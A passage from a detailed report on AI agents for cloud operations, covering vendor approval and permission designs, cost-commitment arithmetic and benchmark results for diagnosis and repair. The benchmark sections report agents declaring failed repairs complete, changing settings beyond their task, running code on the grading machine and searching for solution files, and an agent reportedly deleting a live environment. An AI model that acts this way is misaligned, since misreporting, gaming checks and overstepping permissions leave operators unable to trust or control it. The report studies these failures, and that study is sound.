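Most customers wouldn't need it to, either. Ramakrishnan says that critical vulnerabilities now appear almost daily, and attackers can exploit them before a slow company has patched. Cutting patching time from a week to four hours would reduce the company's exposure time by about 98% and still leave time for tests, a person's approval and a staged release. A faulty patch that reaches every server within seconds could cause a worse outage than the attack it was meant to prevent.

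Stevens's report does not list the actions Incident Command may take, its default settings or who may approve a change. Four months earlier, NeuBird had recommended a cautious approach on its own site. *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook* (Lee, 2026) presented a workflow by two Google reliability engineers as a reference architecture for AI in incident response. In that workflow, the agent can read widely but take only a bounded set of actions, and a human must approve every change in production. Lee notes that the incident in Google's account was simulated, so it shows how Google's engineers think such an agent should work, not how well it performs. A buyer could ask NeuBird whether Incident Command also requires human approval for every production change.

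### Who controls the permission system

A cloud provider can build an agent's limits into the system that checks every request, as AWS does with its temporary policies. Google has given agents their own category of identity, and a customer can set an organisation-wide rule on which categories may receive permissions. Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode* warns administrators that such a rule may block Google's agent until they make an exception. A cautious company can use one rule to keep all agents of this kind from gaining access, whatever an individual team decides.

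An outside company has to ask the customer for access. A cautious buyer can start by giving the agent read-only credentials to investigate problems, and grant more access once it has proved useful. Having to ask probably also explains why these companies put so much work into visible controls, since a customer who already trusts AWS with its servers has less reason to hesitate over AWS's agent than over a startup's.

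But an outside agent depends on the permissions the other system offers. To mute alerts in recent versions of Grafana, a popular monitoring tool, Resolve AI needs one specific permission. In older versions it needs the administrator role, which allows far more than muting. Resolve AI's own execution engine may still do nothing except mute alerts, but Grafana would not enforce that limit.

Edge Delta's levels and Datadog's guardrails also restrict what the vendor's software does with the customer's credentials, but they don't change what the credentials allow. If a fault let the software bypass these controls, or if someone stole the credentials, only the credentials' permissions would limit the damage. A customer who keeps deployments at L0 should therefore also withhold the permission to deploy.

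Datadog is in a stronger position than the other three. Many customers already run its collection program, the Datadog Agent (conventional software, not an AI agent), inside their clusters, and Bits AI can send its Kubernetes repairs through it. Datadog only has to persuade those customers to let the program make changes as well as take measurements, not to install a new one.

Outside companies can also work across several clouds and tools, which helps when a fault begins in one provider's network and shows up in another's database. This advantage is shrinking, at least for diagnosis, because AWS and Microsoft have extended their investigations beyond their own clouds.

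### What customers report

Nearly all the published evidence from customers comes through the vendors, and little of it concerns repairs. In Google's announcement, an engineer at the pet retailer Petco reports 60% fewer contacts with development teams about Google Cloud questions. This saving comes from the assistant answering questions, and the figure doesn't show whether its repairs worked. Datadog's *Bits Investigation* quotes the reliability lead of the Japanese retailer Cainz on the agent's accuracy and speed, and an engineer at the app maker DelightRoom on much shorter repair times, but it gives no figures for either claim.

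NeuBird's customers are anonymous. Ramakrishnan said one had a Slack channel of 900 people just to sort incidents, which illustrates the problem but doesn't show whether the product helped. The interview appeared on theCUBE, a paid media partner of re:Invent, though its publisher states that sponsors have no editorial control. Asan mentions talking with almost every team that evaluated Edge Delta's agents in 2026 but reports no results from them.

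Customers could produce better evidence themselves. Resolve AI's dashboard counts how many proposals people approved, rejected or later revoked, and how many failed after approval. The number revoked is especially useful because it shows how often operators changed their minds after approving. Muting alerts is a modest start, but if a vendor published the same counts for restarts and rollbacks across all its customers, buyers would have a far better basis for deciding when to stop requiring approval for those actions.

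## Agents that provision infrastructure and cut its cost

When an agent is repairing an outage, waiting for approval prolongs the outage. Building new infrastructure and cutting costs are seldom urgent. If a move to a cheaper server has to wait until Monday, the company pays for a few more days of the old one. Approval should therefore be easier to justify for these changes than for repairs, and vendors mostly do ask for it when a language model proposes the change. However, conventional software already resizes and removes servers all day to save money without anyone approving each change.

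### Reviewing a list of differences

Infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform and Pulumi work in two steps. The tool first compares the operators' files with what it has already built and prints a plan of everything it would create, change, replace or delete. If someone accepts the plan, the tool applies it. The commands for these steps are `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` in Terraform, and `pulumi preview` and `pulumi up` in Pulumi.

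Suppose the web shop is setting up its branch in another country. A developer adds a network, two servers and a database to the files, and the plan lists four things to create. If it also lists a change to the existing checkout service, the developer knows something is wrong before the tool builds anything.

Most teams also review the edited files in a pull request, but an edit can look very different from the plan it produces. In another invented example, an agent tidying the shop's files changes the label of one entry from "db" to "orders-db". A reviewer would probably approve this one-word edit. But Terraform and Pulumi identify each resource by its label, so unless the file also declares that both labels refer to the same database, the plan will be to create "orders-db" and delete "db". Applying it would give the shop a new, empty database and delete the one that holds its orders, unless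 someone had protected it against deletion.

A reviewer who reads the plan might catch this, but the plan lists resources without showing how important they are. Deleting every order the shop has ever received takes up one line, just like deleting a forgotten test database. That line is easy to miss if the agent made forty other changes in the same pull request.

Pulumi has built a code reviewer to address this gap. Pulumi's *Neo code reviews* explains that an ordinary code-review agent can't reliably predict what an infrastructure change will do, because it sees neither the preview nor the current state of the cloud. Pulumi's reviewer reads both and comments on the lines that need attention. According to Pulumi's *Code reviews*, the reviewer does not block the merge, so a person can still accept the change without reading the comments. By default, it also skips pull requests opened by bots,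 which may include those from Pulumi's own agent.

### Pulumi Neo and its three modes

That agent, Neo, writes infrastructure code, previews the result and can apply it. It has no identity of its own. It acts as the user who started the task and can do only what that user could do, much like Google's agent in its chat panel. Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model* describes three approval modes:

| Action | Review | Balanced | Auto |
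|---|---|---|---|
| Run a preview | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Open a pull request | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Apply the change with `pulumi up` | Asks | Asks | Runs |

Pulumi's *Neo Gets Smarter*, which announced the modes, argues that the right amount of oversight depends on the task. Building a new development environment carries little risk, while a change to shared infrastructure needs more scrutiny. Balanced mode is probably the best fit for most production work, since previews change nothing and pull requests have no effect until somebody merges them. Review mode asks about previews and pull requests too, which gives the user more chances to stop Neo but also more prompts to click through.

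According to Pulumi, Neo's pull requests give the reviewer a description of the problem, a list of the modified resources, a summary of the preview and a link back to the task. For the mislabelled database, the list and the summary would be the most useful parts to read, since the description would presumably be about tidying up labels.

A user can skip approval by choosing Auto. An administrator can set a stricter mode as the organisation's default, but users can override it for each task. Neo also has a Plan Mode, in which it researches the job and agrees on an approach with the user before starting. Pulumi recommends this mode when Neo will then run without step-by-step oversight, and calls approval of the plan the "key control point". But the plan is separate from the tool's list of differences, so a user could agree to "make the labels consistent", switch to Auto and never see the line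 showing that a database will be deleted.

The person who gives Neo a task may also be able to approve the resulting change. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but Neo opens its pull requests through an app that the whole organisation shares, so GitHub would not treat that person as the author. A team that relies on review by a second person should check that its rules require it for Neo's pull requests.

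### What Neo's read-only mode leaves open

Neo can also run on a schedule, for example to look for outdated settings every night. Unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise, scheduled tasks run with automatic approval and read-only permissions. These defaults are sensible because nobody is there at night to approve actions. Pulumi recommends the same combination for ordinary tasks and tells users they can trust that the result will be a pull request, not a change in production.

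According to the more careful reference page on permissions, read-only mode blocks changes to Pulumi's own service but does not technically stop Neo from opening the stores where a company keeps its passwords and cloud credentials. Neo can open any store the user is allowed to open, and it can use the credentials inside to reach the company's AWS, Azure or Google Cloud account. In that account, read-only mode relies only on an instruction telling the model not to change anything. If the credentials allow deletion, a scheduled "read-only" task could in principle delete a server with nobody watching.

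Neo doesn't ask before opening these stores in any of the three approval modes. Pulumi designed it this way because an investigation involves many small reads, and users would tire of approving them. It therefore advises customers to set boundaries through permissions rather than rely on approval prompts. A company can put read-only cloud credentials in the stores Neo uses and require a reviewer's consent each time anyone opens the most sensitive stores.

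Giving a scheduled task full permissions so that it can apply its fixes opens another gap. Pulumi falls back to automatic approval unless the user or the organisation has set a stricter mode, so the task can otherwise change production without a person's approval. Azure SRE Agent's response plans have much the same problem.

Code review, too, covers only what a company manages as code. Neo edits some other settings, such as those that control how a deployment runs, directly through Pulumi's API.

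### Azure Copilot's deployment agent

Microsoft's deployment agent, part of the Azure Copilot assistant in the Azure web portal, stops earlier. It was still in preview when Microsoft demonstrated it at its 2026 infrastructure summit. A user describes a workload in ordinary language. For a website with certain traffic, storage and caching needs, the agent might recommend a web hosting service, a SQL database and a Redis cache, with sizes and names for each, according to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025).

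According to Microsoft's Pierre Roman, the agent first asks about anything unclear, such as the region or the expected load. It then drafts a plan with a reason for every resource, and other checks test the plan against Microsoft's guidelines on reliability, security, cost, operations and performance. If the plan fails, the agent writes a new one and tries again. The user reads the version that passes, along with its trade-offs, and can ask for changes. The agent writes the Terraform code only after the user approves the plan, and it also checks the code for syntax errors.

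The user therefore reviews the design before any code exists, when a mistake such as the wrong kind of database is easiest to correct. The agent then provides the code as files to edit or, according to Microsoft, as a draft pull request, and the user still has to deploy it. Microsoft promises that the agents in Azure Copilot perform no action without approval, and Azure's usual access rules and policies apply to the deployment.

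But the plan the user approves describes what the agent would build, not how this differs from what is already there. This hardly matters for a new workload, where everything is new, but it would matter a great deal for the shop's existing database. Roman notes that the agent currently works best for new workloads and that Microsoft is working on support for existing ones. Once that support arrives, users will need to read Terraform's own list of differences as well as the agent's explanation.

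When no user is present to confirm an agent's actions, approval can happen through a pull request. Git-Ape, an open-source project on Microsoft's Azure site, has instructions for an agent that starts work from a written request and must not ask anyone for confirmation. The agent puts its files in a pull request, and a conventional program works out what would change and posts the result as a comment. Deployment starts when someone merges the pull request, or types a deploy command after someone has approved it. A person still authorises the change, but a reviewer used to merging ordinary code may overlook that merging also starts deployment.

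### AWS FinOps Agent can write a ticket

In FinOps, short for financial operations, finance staff and engineers manage cloud spending together. AWS (2026) announced a preview of its FinOps Agent on 9 June. The agent answers questions about the bill, writes reports and investigates sudden jumps in cost by matching them with the log of who changed what. It also passes on recommendations from AWS's older cost tools about idle or oversized resources, but does no optimisation analysis of its own.

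At the launch, AWS's Bradford Lyman said that FinOps should be "effortless, intelligent and autonomous". Yet the agent could not change any infrastructure or apply any of its recommendations, as TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) points out. It can affect other systems in just three ways, by creating an issue in Jira (a widely used system for tracking work), commenting on one, and posting a message in Slack. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* sets out when a person has to agree:

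| What starts the action | Create or comment on a Jira issue | Post to Slack |
|---|---|---|
| A chat, or a task run on demand | Asks first | Posts without asking |
| A schedule or an event, such as a jump in cost | Acts without asking | Posts without asking |

The agent asks for approval in a chat, where someone can answer at once. It acts without asking when nobody is watching, because a report due at six in the morning would otherwise be delayed until someone replied. AWS treats setting up the automation as standing approval for the tickets it will create. Customers can read every action afterwards in the task history.

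The agent can do little direct harm, since a mistaken ticket wastes an engineer's time but someone can close it. The greater risk is that an engineer believes it. AWS warns that the agent may name the wrong cause for a jump in cost, and a ticket recommending the removal of an "idle" server could lead someone to delete the standby machine that the shop keeps for emergencies. Slack messages get less protection than tickets, although they are harder to take back because colleagues may read the figures before anyone deletes the post.

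Read access also carries some risk. IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026), an entry in a public tracker of AWS permissions, describes the ready-made policy that AWS published for the agent on 20 November. The policy names 239 operations across 41 services. One of them reads the settings of Lambda programs, and developers often leave passwords in those settings. An agent that only writes tickets and messages could still include a password in one of them.

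AWS's Well-Architected Agent, announced in preview around the start of October 2026, goes a little further. It recommends improvements to cost, security and reliability and supplies "ready-to-implement fixes". Ghoshal (2026) reports in *AWS seeks to automate cloud optimization with new AI agent* that analysts warned its performance would depend on context. Cost advice often depends on context, because servers that stand idle for eleven months of the year may be there for the holiday sale.

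Some large customers have built their own cost agents. The advertising company The Trade Desk moved from manual cost audits to agents that investigate its AWS usage and point out savings, according to a session description in *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide* (Bhat, 2026).

### Software that already acts without approval

AWS lets a tool without a language model do much more on its own. *AWS re:Invent 2025 FinOps Updates* (Nhem, 2025) records that AWS added automation at the end of 2025 to Compute Optimizer, one of the older tools whose recommendations FinOps Agent passes on. A customer can write a rule for Compute Optimizer to delete disks that no server is using, on a regular schedule. The rule can exclude disks by label or region, and the tool backs up each disk before deleting it.

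AWS's Ops Agent, by contrast, refuses to delete resources even when an operator approves. The two policies are compatible because Compute Optimizer can delete only one kind of resource, under conditions the customer wrote, and the disk can be restored from the copy. An agent that decides for itself what to delete lacks these safeguards.

In a post on trust in cost automation, AWS ranks its products in four tiers. The lowest covers reading and reporting, the second changes that a person approves one at a time, and the third rules like the one for unused disks. FinOps Agent is in the top tier, autonomy with boundaries, but the work listed for that tier is monitoring, reporting and ticketing. The product that AWS ranks as the most autonomous can therefore change less than the one below it. The ranking measures how freely a tool chooses its own steps, so a buyer also needs to know what those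 steps can do.

Karpenter, an open-source program that began at AWS, acts even more often. It manages the servers on which Kubernetes runs a company's programs. When programs are waiting for space, Karpenter rents another server. When the programs on a half-empty server would fit elsewhere, it has Kubernetes start new copies of them on other machines and then gives the server back. It may also replace an expensive server with a cheaper one. Commercial products such as Cast AI and ScaleOps likewise adjust servers or the resources reserved for each program without a person approving each change.

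These tools work under much the same conditions as Google's Autopilot. They have few kinds of action to choose from, and the programs they move can tolerate briefly losing a copy. Databases rarely can, and operators treat them differently. *Build an RDS Cost Agent* (2026), a post on the small engineering blog DevToCash, describes how Karpenter manages the ordinary servers in many companies while the databases keep the size someone chose during a migration years ago, even if they use 4% of their processor capacity. Correcting this might save a few hundred dollars a month per database, but a botched change could cause an outage and lose data. The post proposes an agent that gathers the evidence and submits each fix as a pull request.

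Few independent measurements exist of what these tools save. Google's before-and-after comparison of 500 jobs under Autopilot is still among the better ones, but outsiders can't buy Autopilot. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker and AWS customer, reports in an account published by AWS that the unit cost of its rented servers fell 9% and their utilisation rose from 60% to 91%. If both figures covered the same work on the same servers, the company would have needed about a third fewer servers (60 ÷ 91 is 0.66), and the cost of that work should have fallen by far more than 9%. The two figures probably measure different things. GlobalFoundries also made several changes at once, including better use of discounts, so its results don't show the effect of automatic resizing alone.

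### Why buying capacity is different

The other main way to cut a cloud bill is to commit to future spending in return for a lower price. With AWS Savings Plans, a customer commits to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years, and AWS charges that amount whether or not the customer uses the capacity. AWS takes back smaller plans within a few days of purchase, but otherwise the customer has to pay until the term ends. DevToCash's *Build a Savings Plans Coverage Agent* (2026) is therefore nearly right to call this commitment the only cost decision that operators can't undo.

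Suppose a server costs $1 an hour at the ordinary price and a one-year commitment costs 70% of that. A year has 8,760 hours, so the commitment costs $6,132 however much the shop uses the server. Without it, the shop would pay $1 for each hour of use. The saving is therefore

saving = $8,760 × (share of the year in use − 0.7)

| Share of the year in use | Ordinary price | With the commitment | Saving |
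|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8,760 | $6,132 | $2,628 |
| 80% | $7,008 | $6,132 | $876 |
| 70% | $6,132 | $6,132 | $0 |
| 50% | $4,380 | $6,132 | −$1,752 |

The commitment saves money only if the shop uses the capacity more than 70% of the time. If a server runs continuously from 1 January, the purchase breaks even around the middle of September.

A mistaken resize can be reversed quickly. If an agent moves the checkout service to a server half the size at 14:00 and pages slow down, an operator or the agent can move it back by 14:15. The shop can't recover the orders it lost in between, but the harm stops once the service is back on the larger server. If an agent buys the wrong commitment and someone notices three weeks later, the shop will pay for the mistake for another eleven months. An outcome audit can end the harm from a bad resize, but after a bad commitment it can only record the loss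 and prevent the next purchase.

Two correct decisions can also add up to a loss. Say the shop runs ten such servers all day and commits to all ten, which costs $7 an hour instead of $10. A month later, a resizing tool finds that six are enough. The shop still pays $7 an hour, though six servers would cost $6 at ordinary prices. If it had resized first and then committed to six, it would pay $4.20. When separate agents handle resizing and discounts, someone has to make sure that resizing comes first and that the purchasing agent has the resizing agent's planned changes.

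How much to buy also depends on which data an agent can access. In an AWS example, the recommended commitment for a company as a whole is $100 an hour, but the recommendations for its separate accounts total only $70, a difference of about $263,000 over a year. Combined use is usually steadier because one team's quiet hours coincide with another's busy ones.

Never buying a commitment would also cost the shop $2,628 a year in missed savings on a server in constant use. DevToCash estimates that most companies cover only 30–50% of their eligible use with commitments, sometimes for years, because nobody wants to be responsible for committing $18 an hour (about $158,000 a year) just before another team moves half the work elsewhere. The agent it proposes calculates a safe amount to commit, and a person makes the purchase. AWS also lets customers simulate a purchase before they commit.

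Experience helps only a little in deciding when to drop human approval. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* advises companies to give agents more autonomy as audit evidence accumulates. A resizing tool produces such evidence every day, but a company that buys one large commitment a year learns how good the decision was only at the end of the term, when its systems may have changed.

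Some companies let outside services buy cloud commitments for them. One such service, nOps, continuously adjusts a customer's commitments in small amounts and takes its fee from the savings. It advertises "no possible downside" because customers who save nothing pay no fee. They may still have to pay for unused commitments, depending on who holds the commitments and the terms of the contract.

Buying commitments in small amounts makes mistakes cheaper. Suppose a company wants commitments of $10 an hour. It could buy them all at once, or hold 50 commitments of $0.20 an hour, with one expiring each week. If its needs then drop to $9 an hour, the single purchase could waste $1 an hour for up to a year, or as much as $8,760. With the smaller commitments, the company could stop renewing and shed the excess in five weeks, wasting about $500. If its needs fell by half, though, this would take about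 25 weeks.

Each of the small purchases commits the company to $1,752 and can't be undone after AWS's return period of a few days. A person could easily approve one a week, but a service that adjusts commitments for hundreds of customers every hour couldn't wait for each customer's approval. As with Autopilot, automation is tolerable because each mistake is small. A faulty forecast could still lead to the same bad purchase week after week, so a customer who delegates the buying should also limit the total commitment.

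## Benchmark tests of diagnosis and repair

Most accuracy figures for operations agents come from vendors or their customers, who often can't be sure what caused an incident. Researchers avoid this problem by causing the faults themselves. They deploy a realistic application, send it artificial traffic, break something and give an agent the tools an operator would use. Because they know what they broke, they can score the agent's diagnosis. If the application is running live, they can also check the repair.

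A benchmark is a standard set of diagnosis and repair tasks. It can score four stages separately: noticing that something is wrong (detection), naming the faulty component (localisation), explaining the fault (root-cause analysis) and restoring the application (mitigation). An agent that does well on the first three and badly on the fourth could still investigate alone while people make the repairs.

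### One fault from start to score

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 90 tasks. One task uses Social Network, a demonstration application made of many small services. The benchmark deploys the application, starts the traffic and then changes the user service's network port, so requests to it fail. Services that depend on it start to fail too.

The agent can search metrics, logs and request traces, and it can run Kubernetes commands. Agents typically ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. The agent first submits a diagnosis in plain English. A language model compares this with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions in three groups. The groups cover whether the agent found the service where the fault began, gave concrete details such as the wrong port number, and got the extent of the damage right. The three groups count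 equally, and the agent needs at least 7/9 to pass. An agent that blames the right service but can't say what is wrong with it gets at most 2/3 and fails. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time.

The agent then repairs the fault, without being told whether its diagnosis was right, and reports when it has finished. A conventional program checks that the port is correct again, that users' requests succeed and that the application is healthy. The agent passes the task only if both the diagnosis and the repair pass.

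### AIOpsLab and ITBench

The first live benchmarks appeared in 2025. Microsoft and university researchers built AIOpsLab, which Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *AIOpsLab*, presented as a way to develop and evaluate agents for autonomous clouds. It scores the four stages as separate tasks. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* lists these results for three agents that all use GPT-4:

| Agent | Detection | Localisation | Root cause | Mitigation |
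|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a command line | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% |
| FLASH | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
| OpsAgent | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |

The software around the model made a large difference, since OpsAgent repaired more than twice as many faults as GPT-4 with only a command line. FLASH repaired more faults than it diagnosed.

IBM's ITBench covers security and cost as well as reliability. In the first version of *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best model, GPT-4o, found the cause in 13.8% of reliability scenarios and repaired 11.4%, but the paper wrongly described the 13.8% as the share resolved. It also reported that agents resolved none of the cost scenarios, of which there were only two, one involving a badly configured autoscaler that kept starting unneeded copies of a program. The version published in July 2025 reported 11.4% for reliability and 25.8% for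 a larger set of cost scenarios.

These results are now out of date. Clark and colleagues included 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench in SREGym, and by May 2026 the best agent repaired 83% of them. The two benchmarks had checked repairs differently, so the 83% isn't exactly comparable with the 11.4%, but the improvement is too large for differences in scoring alone to explain.

### Scores in 2026

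Four newer sets of results show how well agents do now. Apart from SREGym, the easiest to follow over time is Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tests only diagnosis. It gives a model recorded data from 59 incidents, and the model must name the components that caused each one. In one incident, users see errors on a shop's front page because a network policy blocks all its ports. A model that misses any cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming the right policy and one service that wasn't a cause scores 50%. The best model scored 47% in May.

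In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on continuous operation. They injected about sixty faults into an application within an hour, with around six active at any time. Nobody told the agent when a fault began, but it could check the alerts and act every two minutes.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks and the strictest test of repair. Its three applications are real online-shop software, real business software and a 45-service imitation of the chat service Slack. Each repair must pass two checks. The outcome check measures errors and speed for three minutes after the agent has finished, while traffic continues. The safety check restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent left protected data intact and changed only what the task allowed.

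| Benchmark | Results from | What the agent must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | Clark and colleagues, May 2026 | Diagnose and repair a live failure | 61% |
| SRE-Marathon | Tian and colleagues, September 2026 | Handle some sixty overlapping faults | 41 points out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena | Fu and colleagues, October 2026 | Make a safe repair that lasts | 64% |
| ITBench-AA | Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, November 2026 | Name the causes from recorded data | 56% |

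The benchmarks measure different things and tested different models, so a score of 64% on one can't be ranked against 61% on another. The 64% came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 59% across all its settings, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 54%. SRE-Marathon used only cheaper models, on a budget of less than $8 a run, so its scores should understate what the strongest models can do.

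With 20 tasks and three attempts at each, the 64% also has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points either way, so this evidence is too weak to justify choosing GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. None of these results cover AWS Ops Agent (called AWS DevOps Agent when the tests ran) or Azure SRE Agent. These products could do better than a general coding agent on the same task because they have their own tools, dependency maps and notes from past incidents. Still, the best diagnosis scores are far below the 94% root-cause accuracy that AWS's users reported.

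### From the right diagnosis to the right repair

Root-cause accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether an agent can repair a failure. In SREGym, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got the best overall result. Out of 100 attempts without distractions, it diagnosed and repaired about 61 failures. It diagnosed another 12 correctly but failed to repair them, repaired 15 that it had misdiagnosed, and failed at both in the remaining 12.

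Operators might welcome those 15 repairs. The operator of the slow web shop also rolled back the release before knowing about the unclosed connection. Clark and colleagues saw agents make repairs without knowing the cause in two ways. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. The second approach takes several attempts, and each failed attempt on a real system changes production.

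A repair can also remove the symptom without fixing the cause, as restarting a leaking service does. ITBench counted a repair as successful when the alert cleared, and Clark and colleagues report that a program that only kept restarting things could pass 8 of the benchmark's 18 repair problems. Incident-Arena's safety check is meant to catch such repairs.

Of the 1,948 failed attempts in Incident-Arena, 782 involved a change that was in place when the agent reported success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756 attempts, including some of the same ones, the agent reported success while the service was still too slow or returning errors.

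Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts but passed only 59% of them. In about half of the failures, the repair was right but the application had not recovered, usually because the agent had not cleaned up a backlog or duplicate records left by the fault. In most of the other failures, the agent failed the safety check, often because it kept changing settings after fixing the problem. One common mistake was raising the limit on database connections to the right value and then past the permitted maximum.

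Agents declared 549 of 595 partial repairs complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An outcome audit that relies on the agent's own report would miss most of these failures. The audit needs measurements that the agent doesn't control, taken for long enough to show whether the fault returns.

Giving the models more time to reason barely helped. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the average pass rate rose from 39% to 44%, which is within the margin of error, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

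### Harm done on the way

An agent can fix a fault but break something else. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), a framework for assessing cloud operations agents, warns that an agent may appear to perform well while violating policies or skipping checks, because most evaluations measure only whether it finished the task.

In Incident-Arena, agents failed 448 of the 3,000 attempts, or about 15%, because they changed a setting that the task did not allow them to change. In more than half of these, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. These agents had narrow permissions, and the same behavior could do more damage with the broad role that AWS or Azure customers can grant.

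Tian and colleagues compared each run with an identical one in which nobody intervened. They tested 19 combinations of agent and model, and in seven of them users got worse service with the agent than without it. In the worst case, the agent increased the number of failed and slow requests by half. Some of this may be chance, since each figure averages only three runs. One agent took between a fifth and a third of its actions on services the incident had not affected. None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole application.

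The agents also did poorly in that test, where no combination repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. But each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, so people might not have done much better. A simple rule-based program with no language model came second overall, mainly because it grouped alerts and named causes well. When the researchers gave one agent five faults instead of sixty, it handled 17% from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

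Fu and colleagues summarise three other studies from 2026 with similar findings. In R2Act, models chose an invalid recovery action for 40–62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In another study, coding agents with vague instructions overstepped the limits of their task in 56–68% of runs. The third, DBA-Bench, includes a human comparison, unlike the other benchmarks. Database administrators safely repaired 93% of its scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 18%. That gap is much wider than most results for web applications would suggest, and it supports keeping agents away from databases for longer than from services that can be restarted without harm.

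Agents also tried to cheat. In an early version of one Incident-Arena task, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment that let it run programs on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues then found suspicious behaviour in every model, such as looking for files with the solution, although their automated judges often disagreed about which attempts were suspicious. An operations agent judged by whether an alert clears could take a similar shortcut by muting the alert.

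### Repeated runs, unfamiliar faults and larger systems

The same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Jha and colleagues ran each ITBench scenario ten times. In one scenario, GPT-4o found the cause in eight runs and repaired the fault in five. In another, it found the cause in only one run, and a benchmark that ran only that attempt would have listed the scenario as solved. The researchers attribute the variation to small differences in live telemetry, which lead the model to take different steps. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be steadier, but Incident-Arena and SREGym still used three attempts per task.

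The agents did much worse on faults unlike those in earlier benchmarks. SREGym has 13 problems of kinds that AIOpsLab and ITBench lacked, including faulty disks and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. On these, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis and repair fell from 61% to 28%, and two other agents fell below 20%. When a disk returned occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested checking the disk. A company's most serious incidents are often its least familiar ones, because its staff will have fixed the common faults or automated their repair.

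Unrelated disturbances also misled the agents. SREGym can add small problems that resolve by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. With these present, the share of failures that the three stronger agents diagnosed correctly fell by about ten percentage points. They tended to settle on the first thing that looked wrong, and some ignored evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit that explanation. AWS's competing hypotheses are meant to prevent this, but AWS has not published results showing whether they do.

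The effect of system size is harder to test. The applications in these benchmarks have 11 to about 45 services, but in the Alibaba records that Bindschaedler examined, restarting one service could affect 177 others. A larger system has more possible causes for a failure, more unrelated noise and more ways for a repair to do harm, so scores on the test applications probably overstate how safely an agent could act in a larger system.

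Some features of the tests put the agents at a disadvantage. Incident-Arena gives them an hour and no colleague to ask, and it counts an attempt as failed if the model repeatedly refuses because the task looks like hacking. A company using these agents can avoid some of these problems.

### Why 90% accuracy is not enough to decide

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right on each of 200 incidents a year. It will be wrong about 20 times. If it only writes reports, those are 20 wrong reports, which may waste an operator's time. If it acts on its conclusions, what matters is how many of the 20 lead to a change and how many of those changes nobody can undo:

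lasting mistakes = incidents × error rate × share acted on × share that can't be undone

The following agents and percentages are invented. The first agent may run any command without approval. The second is the same agent, but a person stops half of its wrong changes. The third is less accurate and may only restart services and roll back releases. It passes everything else to an operator.

| Agent | Wrong answers | Acted on | Can't be undone | Lasting mistakes a year |
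|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, any command | 20 | 100% | 15% | 3 |
| 90% accurate, with approval | 20 | 50% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 80% accurate, restarts and rollbacks only | 40 | 60% | 2% | About 0.5 |

The third agent is wrong twice as often as the first but makes one-sixth as many lasting mistakes. It also makes 24 pointless restarts or rollbacks, each of which delays the real repair. Even so, a company that chose among these agents by accuracy alone would pick the most dangerous one.

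The 90% score also doesn't show which incidents an agent fails on. One agent might fail on the same 20 every time, all of them database faults, while another might fail at random on any incident. Both would get the same score in a single run. Operators could make the first much safer by keeping it away from databases, but they would have no similar fix for the second. Distinguishing the two requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

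*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, sensibly proposes that an agent should get more authority only after tests at that level show that the system recovers and the side effects are acceptable. By this rule, a high score on ITBench-AA would justify letting an agent investigate, but not letting it restart anything. Incident-Arena comes closer to testing an agent that acts alone, and the best agent in that benchmark failed more than a third of the time.

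SREGym is open source and lets users add their own applications and faults, so a company can test an agent on its own software instead of relying on averages from other people's systems. A team that wants its agent to roll back the checkout service without approval could break a test copy of the shop in ten different ways, run each fault several times, and count both the wrong rollbacks and the successful ones. Some faults should be ones a rollback can't fix, so the team can see whether the agent correctly leaves the service unchanged.

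## The AWS outage of October 2025 and the Kiro deletion of December 2025

In late 2025, AWS had two failures in live systems, which it could not reset the way a team can reset a test copy of its shop. On 19 and 20 October, conventional software with no language model removed the address of a database service and disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. In mid-December, AWS's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted the live environment of a cost-reporting service. Human approval would probably have stopped the December deletion, but it would have been impractical in October, and waiting for it could have made the fault more likely.

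### How DynamoDB lost its address

The October outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS's customers and many of its own services depend on. Programs reach DynamoDB by name, and DNS translates the name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records and use software to update them frequently as AWS adds capacity or hardware fails.

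AWS had split this work between two programs. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan, which listed the load balancers for each endpoint (a name programs use to reach the service) and the share of traffic each load balancer should get. The DNS Enactor then applied the plan to one endpoint at a time. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

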